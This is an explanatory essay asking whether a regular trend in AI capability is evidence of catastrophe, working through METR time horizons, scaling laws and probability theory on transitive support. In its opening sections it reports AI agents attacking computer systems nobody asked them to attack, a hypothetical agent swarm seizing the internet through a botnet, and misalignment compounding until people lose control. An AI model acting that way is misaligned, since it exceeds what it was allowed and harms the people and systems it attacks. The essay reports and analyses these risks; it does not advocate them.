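# Whether a Predictable Trend in AI Capability Is Evidence of Catastrophic Risk

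## The step from a capability trend to a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can do far more than the systems of a few years ago, and on several tests their improvement has followed a fairly regular curve. Researchers extend those curves to estimate what the next systems will be able to do. A separate discussion concerns catastrophe: whether AI might help someone start a pandemic, bring down computer networks that a country depends on, or slip out of human control. Some people pass straight from the first subject to the second. Their inference, in its plainest form, runs:

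> AI capability rises predictably. So an AI catastrophe is likely.

A claim about the trend in what machines can do and a prediction of catastrophe for people could both be true, but the prediction doesn't follow from the trend without further premises. People who accept the same trend disagree about what those premises are and whether they hold.

Published versions of this argument are more hedged, but Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 newsletter post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes close. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, less than a year away. He says this might not happen if someone stops the companies,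 the estimates are wrong, or a bottleneck appears. If it does happen that fast, he expects it to go badly and to be "likely to cause everyone to die", though he allows that it might go well.

### One text, from curve to danger

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 blog post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is a useful example because it goes from a measured trend to a possible disaster and indicates the writers' confidence along the way.

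Favaro and Clark begin with the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's Claude models can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a person. The figure was about four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. They put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from an earlier seven, and conclude that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could complete tasks that take a person weeks. Three doublings a year would multiply twelve hours by eight, giving 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour working days.

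The paper also cites evidence from inside Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 (a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times). Based on this evidence, the paper considers the prospect of recursive self-improvement, which it calls "not inevitable" but says could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

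They write that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". When Scientific American covered the post, it likewise reported that the development "could" increase that risk.

Later in the piece, Favaro and Clark describe three futures. In one, the trend stalls, which they consider unlikely. In another, AI does much of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction. They think the evidence points to this future, and they add that such productivity could also serve mass surveillance or tailored manipulation. The third is full recursive self-improvement, which they call plausible. They say they are least certain about what would happen in that future to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare misbehaviour of present models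 might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

The text claims fairly confidently that AI systems will become much more capable. It also predicts the length of task they will handle by a given date if the trend continues, and says that one possible result might raise a risk. It gives no probability of catastrophe and does not say that catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further three months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet,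 a network of hijacked machines. That worry depends on capability growing and on misalignment staying about as bad as it was, and a capability trend doesn't establish the second.

Amodei should not be read as inferring catastrophe from the capability trend alone, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable false. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

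### Capability, harm, and what lies between them

Capability means what an AI system can do when someone sets it to a task. A model that could write a working computer virus has that capability even if no one ever uses it. Harm means actual damage to people, property or institutions.

Catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, but writers differ on how large. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Amodei measures the damage in his botnet example in hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz uses the word to mean the death of everyone. Two estimates of the probability of "catastrophe" may therefore refer to quite different events.

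A capability trend is a regular change in a measure of capability, over time or as developers use more computing power. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Favaro and Clark rely on. METR scores the difficulty of each task in a large set by how long people took to complete it. AI models then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

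The term "time horizon" is easy to misread, and MIT Technology Review thinks METR's chart has often misled people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best current models at about a week. At the 50% level, a week-long horizon means that a model fails about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person a week. It doesn't mean that the model runs for a week or can do whatever a person does in a week.

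A scaling law is a different sort of object. It is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power behind it. For a language model, prediction error is roughly how badly it guesses the next piece of a text. A simple version is

L = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the computing power, and researchers estimate the positive constants L₀, a and b from data. Each doubling of C shrinks the part of the error above the floor L₀ by the same proportion. Nothing in the formula refers to an exam, a job or a cyberattack. When Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities, he is adding a second claim, that lower prediction error brings wider ability.

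The terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability, from the study of accidents and natural disasters, help explain the step from capability to harm. On an icy pavement, the ice is the hazard, a source of possible harm. Exposure is what lies within the hazard's reach, in this case the people who walk on the pavement. Vulnerability is how badly a fall would injure them, and it is higher for a man of eighty-five with brittle bones than for a child in a padded snowsuit. If everybody stays at home, the ice injures nobody. A weather service can forecast the frost very well and still have little idea how many hips will break, because it doesn't know who will go out or whether the council has spread grit.

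Chin treats an AI model's capability as the hazard in most of his scenarios because the same capability may or may not lead to harm. A model that is good at biology can help with medical research or with a weapon. For an attack on computers, the hazard is a model that can find flaws in software. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. The exposure is the machines that run the flawed software and that an attacker can reach. Vulnerability here means how much stops working once the attacker is in, though security engineers use the word for the flaw itself. Defenders who find a flaw first can patch it, so a model's ability to find flaws can also reduce the exposure.

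Capability can turn into harm through the AI system's own conduct or through a person who uses it. In the first case, the system's propensity matters, meaning how readily it behaves in a given way rather than whether it can. Misalignment is a propensity. In the second case, what matters is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than without it. A model may answer difficult questions about pathogens correctly and still give little uplift to someone who has no laboratory or who already has an expert's help.

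### Direction, rate, date, consequences

In the plain inference, "predictable" can describe the direction of a trend, its rate, the date when a particular ability arrives, or what happens after it arrives. Knowing one of these is not enough to know the next.

The direction of AI progress is easier to predict than its speed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than a hundred specialists worked on, says most experts expect AI to keep improving. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically. METR's study of Anthropic shows similar uncertainty about speed at a single company. METR's central estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as between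 March 2024 and October 2025, but the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Capability rises across that whole range, but three years of progress at the old pace would take one year at the top of the range and about two years and four months at the bottom.

The rate also depends on what one measures, and it seems less well known than the direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its internal research work, and finds that the length of task AI could complete there grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. In METR's own update of the chart, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

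Even if someone knew the rate exactly, the date of a particular ability could still be a surprise. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where language models did not improve gradually with size but jumped once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers call these "emergent capabilities" and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. Newsroom America describes a more recent example from METR's update. Time horizons were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Nobody can tell from the time-horizon chart which month a model will produce a useful one. Favaro and Clark are similarly unsure about research judgment in general. It may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, or it may need an idea that nobody has had yet.

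Knowing when AI will gain an ability does not settle the consequences, which can remain uncertain even after the ability arrives. AI systems can already find flaws in software, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws present. Bengio and colleagues still consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They also report that medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings have often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals used them widely. Favaro and Clark write that even if AI development became fully automatic, the largest change they consider, they could not predict what it would mean for most people's daily lives, because learning a drug's effects over decades of use would still take decades.

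A person can also be confident about the consequences of advanced AI and have no idea when it will arrive. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually present catastrophe as the default outcome once a superintelligent system exists, without spelling out the physical steps. Someone who accepts such an argument needs the capability trend only to estimate when that system will arrive, not to show that the outcome would be bad.

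### Evidence, strength of evidence, and grounds for action

People who argue over capability curves are often answering different questions: whether the trend is any evidence of catastrophic risk, how strong that evidence is, and whether it is enough to justify action.

Evidence here means a fact that raises the probability of a claim, even slightly. A trend T is evidence for a catastrophe C if P(C | T) > P(C), meaning that C is more probable given T than without that information. A trend can meet this condition and still leave the catastrophe very improbable.

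Evidence can make a harm several times more likely and still leave it improbable, as with the icy pavement. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in a town of 50,000 people, one person breaks a bone in a fall on an ordinary winter day, and five do on an icy one. A forecast of ice is then certainly evidence that a given resident will break a bone tomorrow, and it is moderately strong evidence, since it multiplies the chance by five. But her chance is still only 1 in 10,000, so she will almost certainly be fine. The council should probably grit the pavements anyway, because grit is cheap and treating broken hips is expensive. Whether it should close every school is much less clear, though the forecast is the same. The decision depends on how expensive or disruptive each measure is, how much it would help and how bad the injuries are, as well as on the probability.

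When a critic says that an AI capability curve doesn't show catastrophe to be likely, some listeners take this to mean that the curve is irrelevant, and when someone else calls the curve a reason for concern, listeners take it as a prediction of catastrophe. Meanwhile, governments have to decide what to do before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early action may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

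Favaro and Clark do not claim that catastrophe is likely, but they want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, with ways to verify that every developer has done so. They argue against slowing down without such checks because the least cautious developers might catch up and leave everyone less safe. That objection would apply even if the trend were very strong evidence of danger.

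## When evidence for capability is also evidence for catastrophe

The capability trend may not make a catastrophe more likely, even if it makes highly capable AI more likely and highly capable AI makes a catastrophe more likely. Many people who treat the trend as evidence of catastrophe assume that those two premises are enough.

Let T be the claim that AI capability keeps rising along a regular curve, K the claim that highly capable AI exists by some date, and C the claim that an AI catastrophe occurs. "Not-K" means that highly capable AI doesn't exist by that date, and "supports" means "is evidence for" in the earlier sense. The two-step argument assumes that if T supports K and K supports C, then T supports C.

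### Why support can fail to carry over

Evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for a second claim that the first supports. William Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012) uses the example of a card drawn at random. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to zero, because hearts are the red cards that aren't diamonds.

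Roche and Shogenji give a more everyday case in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. If a woman is an academic philosopher, she is more likely to have a doctorate, and if she has a doctorate, she is more likely to be well paid. It doesn't follow that she is more likely to be well paid if she is an academic philosopher, because the doctorates that lead to high salaries may mostly be in other subjects.

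"Highly capable AI" is a broad category too, like "red card" or "person with a doctorate". It includes AI that arrives after ten years of warning or in a surprising jump, developed by careful or careless people. P(C | K) is an average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. If a regular trend mostly makes the safer ones more likely, it can support K without supporting C.

### Screening off

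Tomoji Shogenji found a condition under which support does carry over, in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). The middle claim has to "screen off" the first claim from the last. Here that means

P(C | K, T) = P(C | K) and P(C | not-K, T) = P(C | not-K)

Once someone knows whether highly capable AI has arrived (K), learning about the trend (T) gives them no further information about the chance of catastrophe (C), which means that K screens off T from C. Shogenji proved that if K screens off T from C, T supports K, and K supports C, then T supports C.

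He argues that the condition usually holds when the first claim is a report and the middle claim is what the report is about. If Smith tells you that a card is red, and you then see that it is, Smith's testimony has no further bearing on whether it is a heart. Similarly, if you already knew everything a model could do, its benchmark score usually wouldn't be further evidence about the damage it could cause. But a capability trend is both a report and the route by which AI became capable, and that route might also affect the risk.

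Suppose for now that it doesn't. Then we can calculate exactly how much T supports C. Whether or not the trend continues, either K or not-K will be true, so the probability of catastrophe given the trend is

P(C | T) = P(K | T) × P(C | K, T) + P(not-K | T) × P(C | not-K, T)

Screening off lets us drop T from the two probabilities of C. Since P(not-K | T) is 1 − P(K | T), the equation becomes

P(C | T) = P(C | not-K) + P(K | T) × [P(C | K) − P(C | not-K)]

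The same reasoning without the information about the trend gives

P(C) = P(C | not-K) + P(K) × [P(C | K) − P(C | not-K)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

P(C | T) − P(C) = [P(K | T) − P(K)] × [P(C | K) − P(C | not-K)]

(Roche's outline of Shogenji's proof has the same quantity in another form, with P(C | K) − P(C) in the second bracket and the whole product divided by 1 − P(K).)

The first bracket is the amount by which the trend raises the probability of highly capable AI. METR's time horizons, scaling laws and other measures of progress can help estimate it. The second bracket is how much more likely a catastrophe is if highly capable AI arrives than if it doesn't. Under screening off, the trend provides no evidence about this difference. Estimating it requires other evidence, such as how AI systems behave, who has access to them, or how well people can defend themselves.

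If the second bracket is zero, the trend isn't evidence of catastrophe, however steep or regular it is. The bracket could even be negative if C included catastrophes of every kind, because capable AI might prevent more pandemics than it causes. The first bracket is also limited, because someone who is already 90% sure that highly capable AI will arrive can become at most 10 percentage points surer.

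Suppose, using invented numbers, that the regular trend has a 40% chance of continuing. Highly capable AI arrives by the date with probability 80% if the trend continues and 30% if it doesn't, so P(K) is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10.4% if highly capable AI arrives by the date and 1% if it doesn't, whether or not the trend continues. Before anyone knows whether the trend will continue, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 10.4% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.7%.

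Then someone learns that the trend continues. The first bracket is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points. The second is 10.4% − 1%, or 9.4 points. Their product is 0.30 × 0.094, or about 2.8 points, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.7% to 8.5%. In this example the two-step argument works and the trend is evidence of catastrophe, though catastrophe is still improbable.

### How much support gets through

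The trend raised the probability of highly capable AI by 30 points and the probability of catastrophe by less than 3. Some weakening of support is inevitable under screening off. In *Dwindling Confirmation* (2014), Roche and Shogenji proved that the first claim in a chain gives less support to each successive claim if each claim supports the next, no claim logically guarantees its neighbour, and each middle claim screens off the first from what follows. Philosophers disagree about how to measure support, but the result holds for all thirteen of the main measures the paper lists.

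They also warn that their theorem doesn't settle how large the loss is, which depends on the measure. In the invented example, support falls from 30 percentage points to 2.8 when measured by differences in probability. It hardly falls when measured by ratios, because the trend makes highly capable AI 1.6 times as likely and catastrophe 1.5 times as likely.

A third measure is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. In the example, the trend raises the probability of highly capable AI from 50% to 80%, which removes 60% of the doubt. Learning that highly capable AI has arrived raises the probability of catastrophe from 5.7% to 10.4%, which removes about 5% of the doubt. Roche and Shogenji note that, on this measure, the support that passes through the chain is the product of the support at each link. The trend therefore removes only about 3% of the doubt about catastrophe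 (60% of 5%).

A chain of evidence can also be much weaker than its individual links. Roche and Shogenji point out that each link could multiply a probability by about 100,000 while the whole chain multiplies it by only 1.01. This can happen when the middle claim starts out so improbable that it remains very improbable even after the first link raises its probability, and the last claim has other, likelier causes.

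The chain from capability to catastrophe could have more than two links. For example, a model may be able to help with a cyberattack, someone may try the attack, it may succeed, and the damage may spread. If screening off holds at every link, the trend supports each later event less than the one before it.

Roche's *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off* shows that however high one sets the bar for "substantial" support, T can give substantial support to K, and K to C, without T giving substantial support to C. Likewise, T can make K likely, and K can make C likely, without T making C likely. Suppose the trend makes highly capable AI 70% likely, and catastrophe is 60% likely with highly capable AI and 1% likely without it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 42%. So catastrophe is less likely than not in this example, even though highly capable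 AI will probably arrive and catastrophe will probably follow if it does.

### When the route matters

Screening off requires the trend to make exactly no difference to the danger of highly capable AI. That is a lot to ask. Roche's weaker condition, from 2012, replaces Shogenji's equalities with inequalities:

P(C | K, T) ≥ P(C | K) and P(C | not-K, T) ≥ P(C | not-K)

Once we know whether highly capable AI has arrived, the trend may now make a catastrophe more likely, but it must not make one less likely. Roche proved that support still carries over under this condition. The earlier formula then gives a minimum, because any extra danger from the trend adds to the product of the two brackets.

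Roche uses a case of this kind that Shogenji had noticed. Living in India makes it more likely that the Dalai Lama speaks Hindi. If he tells you in Hindi that he lives in India, what he says is evidence of where he lives and so, in the ordinary way, evidence that he speaks Hindi. But his use of Hindi is also evidence that he speaks it, and would be even if you already knew he lived in India.

A fast capability trend could also add to the danger by leaving developers less time to test each model before they build the next one. Fast progress may also be a sign that companies are racing each other, which may lead them to release models they would otherwise have held back. In that case, the trend would be evidence of danger even if it caused none of it. When a trend is evidence of added danger in ways like these, Roche and Shogenji's result about shrinking support no longer applies, and the trend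 can support catastrophe as strongly as it supports high capability, or more strongly.

A predictable trend could also reduce the danger. If capability rises along a regular curve, governments and companies can see roughly what is coming, and they might patch software, stockpile vaccines or write rules in time. Whether they do is an empirical question. If preparation works well enough, the trend could be evidence of lower risk rather than higher.

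This example keeps the earlier probabilities for the trend and for highly capable AI, and the 1% chance of catastrophe without highly capable AI. It changes only the chance of catastrophe with highly capable AI, which is now 5% if the AI arrives along a regular curve, because preparation limits the risk, and 20% if it arrives without one. It is easiest to imagine 10,000 possible futures and count them.

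| What happens | Futures | Of which catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular trend, highly capable AI | 3,200 | 160 |
| Regular trend, no highly capable AI | 800 | 8 |
| No regular trend, highly capable AI | 1,800 | 360 |
| No regular trend, no highly capable AI | 4,200 | 42 |

There are 570 catastrophes in total, so the probability of catastrophe is still 5.7%. Highly capable AI arrives in 5,000 futures and 520 of them are catastrophes, so P(C | K) is still 10.4%. Highly capable AI therefore still raises the probability of catastrophe, and the trend still raises the probability of highly capable AI from 50% to 80%. But only 168 of the 4,000 futures with a regular trend are catastrophes, which is 4.2%, so learning that the trend continues should make someone slightly less worried about catastrophe.

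According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the theorem's central insight is that data confirm a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes them probable. A regular trend is therefore evidence of a coming catastrophe if futures with a catastrophe are more likely than futures in general to have had one. In the first version of the example, about 60% of catastrophes follow a regular trend, although only 40% of all futures have one. In the version with preparation, only 29% of catastrophes do.

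In this example, the trend lowers the probability of catastrophe only if preparation is very effective. If preparation only halves the danger, from 20% to 10%, the trend raises the probability of catastrophe from 7.3% to 8.2%. The trend makes highly capable AI about 2.7 times as likely (80% against 30%), so preparation has to reduce the danger by nearly the same factor, to about 8%, to cancel that out. Roche's condition is not met when the danger is halved, because the trend makes catastrophe less likely once we know that highly capable AI has arrived. The trend still supports catastrophe overall, which is consistent with Roche's point that his condition is sufficient for support to carry over but not necessary.

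### High, fast and regular

AI capability is high, it is rising fast, and its rise follows a regular trend. These are different pieces of evidence, though people often conflate them, and they don't all affect the probability of catastrophe in the same way.

The current level of capability is evidence about how much further it has to go to reach K. If two systems improve at the same rate, one that can already do nearly everything K requires is more likely to reach K by a given date than one that can do half of it. A high level is also relevant to harms that today's systems could cause, which we can assess without extrapolating.

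Fast growth makes highly capable AI more likely to arrive by a given date and leaves less time to prepare for it. So speed can raise both the first bracket and the danger of highly capable AI, as in the cases that satisfy Roche's condition.

Regularity is less straightforward because it mostly makes the date easier to predict, which can make early arrival less likely. Suppose one forecaster works from a smooth curve and is 90% sure that highly capable AI will arrive between 2033 and 2037. Another works from an erratic record and spreads her probability evenly over the fifteen years from 2028 to 2042. Both have 2035 as their middle estimate, but the second gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, while the first can give at most 10%. For arrival by the end of 2038, the first gives at least 90% and the second about 73%. So learning that a trend is regular supports K only if the curve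 reaches the required level before the date in question.

A regular trend also gives people warning, but a fast one leaves them less time to act on it. Even an accurate three-year warning is of little use if preparations take five years. A trend that is both regular and fast, as many people believe AI's to be, could therefore raise or lower the danger of highly capable AI.

### Evidence that everyone expected

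Regularity has another effect. If a trend is regular enough to predict, people learn little when it continues.

Someone who is 95% sure that the trend will continue might put the probability of catastrophe at 6% if it does and 2% if it stops. Her overall probability today is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 2%, or 5.8%. If the trend continues for a year, with much better models and heavy news coverage, her probability should rise to 6%. If the trend stops, it should fall to 2%, a change nineteen times as large. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel, so on average she expects no change.

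In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who aren't worried about AI but become much more worried when they try a new model. Their reaction makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but if they had, they should have been worried already.

Carlsmith points out that a rational person can often predict the direction in which she will change her mind, although people commonly misunderstand this idea to mean she never can. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that she will soon be more confident. But she can't expect her confidence to rise on average, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

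One of his examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, involves a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%, so you can predict that you will probably be more worried in a mile. The earlier formula gives the same 2-point rise, by multiplying the 20-point increase in your confidence that there is a waterfall by the 10 points that a waterfall adds to your chance of dying. But if you pass the place where the sign would have been and now think you have a 50% chance of dying, you have made a mistake, because the river looks just as you expected.

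Carlsmith thinks that many people make this mistake about AI because the future feels abstract until it arrives. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". This person puts the chance of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, the person raises the estimate to 50%. If 50% is the right reaction, the person should have said 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%, from the beginning.

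He says he made a similar mistake. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of doom if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

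The more strongly someone expects an event, the less seeing it can raise her estimate of the risk. P(C) can't be smaller than P(T) × P(C | T), so P(C | T) can't be larger than P(C) divided by P(T). The person who put the risk at 5.8% and was 95% sure of the trend can't consistently go above 6.1% when the trend continues, even if she thinks a catastrophe is impossible without it. Carlsmith applies the same limit to the sceptical philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone who shared that estimate, and who thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be as good as it turned out to be, should stay below two in five million after seeing it.

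An expected trend can still matter. For the person at 5.8%, catastrophe is three times as likely if the trend continues as if it stops. The difference between the two probabilities, P(C | T) − P(C | not-T), is 4 percentage points. Roche and Shogenji list this difference among measures of support, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* labels it the "effective" difference. Learning that the trend continued raises her estimate by only 0.2 points because she had already taken nearly all of the trend's effect into account before the year began.

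The same thing happens with evidence that someone has known for years. Once she is certain of a fact, learning it again can't change any of her probabilities, but it would be odd to conclude that the fact supports nothing. Nevin Climenhaga argues from such cases of "old evidence" that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence measures how strongly the evidence supports it, not how confident anybody is. On that view, a critic who says "we already knew about the curve" has given a good reason not to become more worried today, but the curve could still be evidence of risk.

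Someone who expected AI to keep improving at its old pace does learn something from a surprise such as METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic, because they expected the improvement but not its speed. Carlsmith also allows that other kinds of evidence, such as growing agreement among experts, might build up while capability stays on trend. And if a person's old estimate was simply wrong, he thinks it is better to say "oops" and change it than to stay consistent with a mistake.

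### Can anyone put numbers on this?

A sceptic may reply that this arithmetic is pointless because nobody knows the probabilities. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad isn't convinced that estimating AI risk "makes good methodological sense". Carlsmith doesn't think such estimates are hopeless, but he has doubts about how people use them. He imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, changes it to one in 10^40 a second later, and gets a lecture on her irrationality. His own worry about AI also goes up and down from day to day without new evidence to explain it.

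The main result of this section doesn't need accurate numbers, though. One consistent counterexample is enough to show that an argument's form is invalid, and it can be about playing cards. The conditions under which support does carry over can also be applied with very little precision. Someone applying Roche's condition has to judge only whether the trend makes highly capable AI more likely, whether highly capable AI makes catastrophe more likely, and whether the trend leaves the danger from AI at least as great once we know what AI can do. A person can judge these without putting a figure on any of them. Roche's condition is more useful than Shogenji's here because it is often easier to be confident that one probability is at least as large as another than that the two are exactly equal.

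The formula also works with rough ranges. Suppose screening off holds, and someone thinks that the trend makes highly capable AI 10 to 40 percentage points more likely, and that highly capable AI makes catastrophe 1 to 30 points more likely. The trend then raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 to 12 points, so the largest estimate is 120 times the smallest. Most of that uncertainty is about how much highly capable AI raises the probability of catastrophe, which a better measurement of the trend wouldn't narrow. Anyone who thinks this effect is too vague to estimate has no basis for inferring from the trend that catastrophe is likely, or that it is very unlikely.

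The objection is strongest when the trend has two opposing effects, as in the example with preparation. There, the sizes of the effects determine whether a regular trend makes catastrophe more or less likely. Someone who believes that preparation would reduce the danger from 20% to somewhere between 5% and 15% can't tell which, because the break-even point of about 8% lies within that range.

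## How far AI capability can be predicted

A capability trend can be evidence that highly capable AI is likely only to the extent that it helps people predict what later systems will be able to do. How well it does so depends on what they are predicting. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that as developers made language models larger, the models' average prediction error fell smoothly, in line with scaling laws. But specific abilities could appear suddenly, with almost no sign of them in smaller models.

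Their best-known example is addition. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came in versions with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version was correct 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

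Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a language model's abilities to predicting the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for the season. Adding three-digit numbers is a tiny part of what a language model does, so this ability can change abruptly while the model's average performance hardly changes.

### Training error

Researchers can predict a model's training error, its error in predicting text like the text it learned from, better than anything else about the model. OpenAI says in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after training began. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the prediction was accurate.

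The improvement is predictable but requires large increases in computing power. In the formula L = L₀ + a · C^(−b), if b is 0.05, multiplying computing power (C) by ten removes only about 11% of the error above the floor (L₀). Developers also have to increase model size, data and training time together. Ganguli and colleagues compare these to the ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of any one limits the effect of the others.

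Investors care about training error because models with lower error tend to do better on average across many tasks, but a model's training error doesn't determine its score on any given task. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A scaling law for initial training doesn't cover those gains.

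### Averaged benchmark scores

A single benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, is a poor basis for a long-term forecast. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2027 or 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge those systems. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale based on how long they take a person.

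To calculate a time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates h and β from the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is smaller, the gap is wider.

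METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The people who attempt them are skilled professionals new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly between fields. Length is also not the only thing that makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

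METR's November 2026 update reports a week-long time horizon for the best current models. Faisal, citing The Information, says the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), another widely used average, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. In September, Epoch had put GPT-6 Astra at 167 and the trend since 2024 at about 14 points a year. The record therefore rose 7 points in little more than two months, about as much as the trend would predict for half a year.

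Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. But the rule comes from models with scores on both measures, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress, such as that it is exponential or hitting a wall, require a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability works this way. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may be a much smaller improvement than going from one week to two, or a much larger one. The objection matters less for narrow forecasts, because we can extrapolate the time horizon to predict when models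 will complete month-long software tasks without deciding how much "better" those models will be.

### How fast is the trend?

The doubling time depends heavily on which years are included. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

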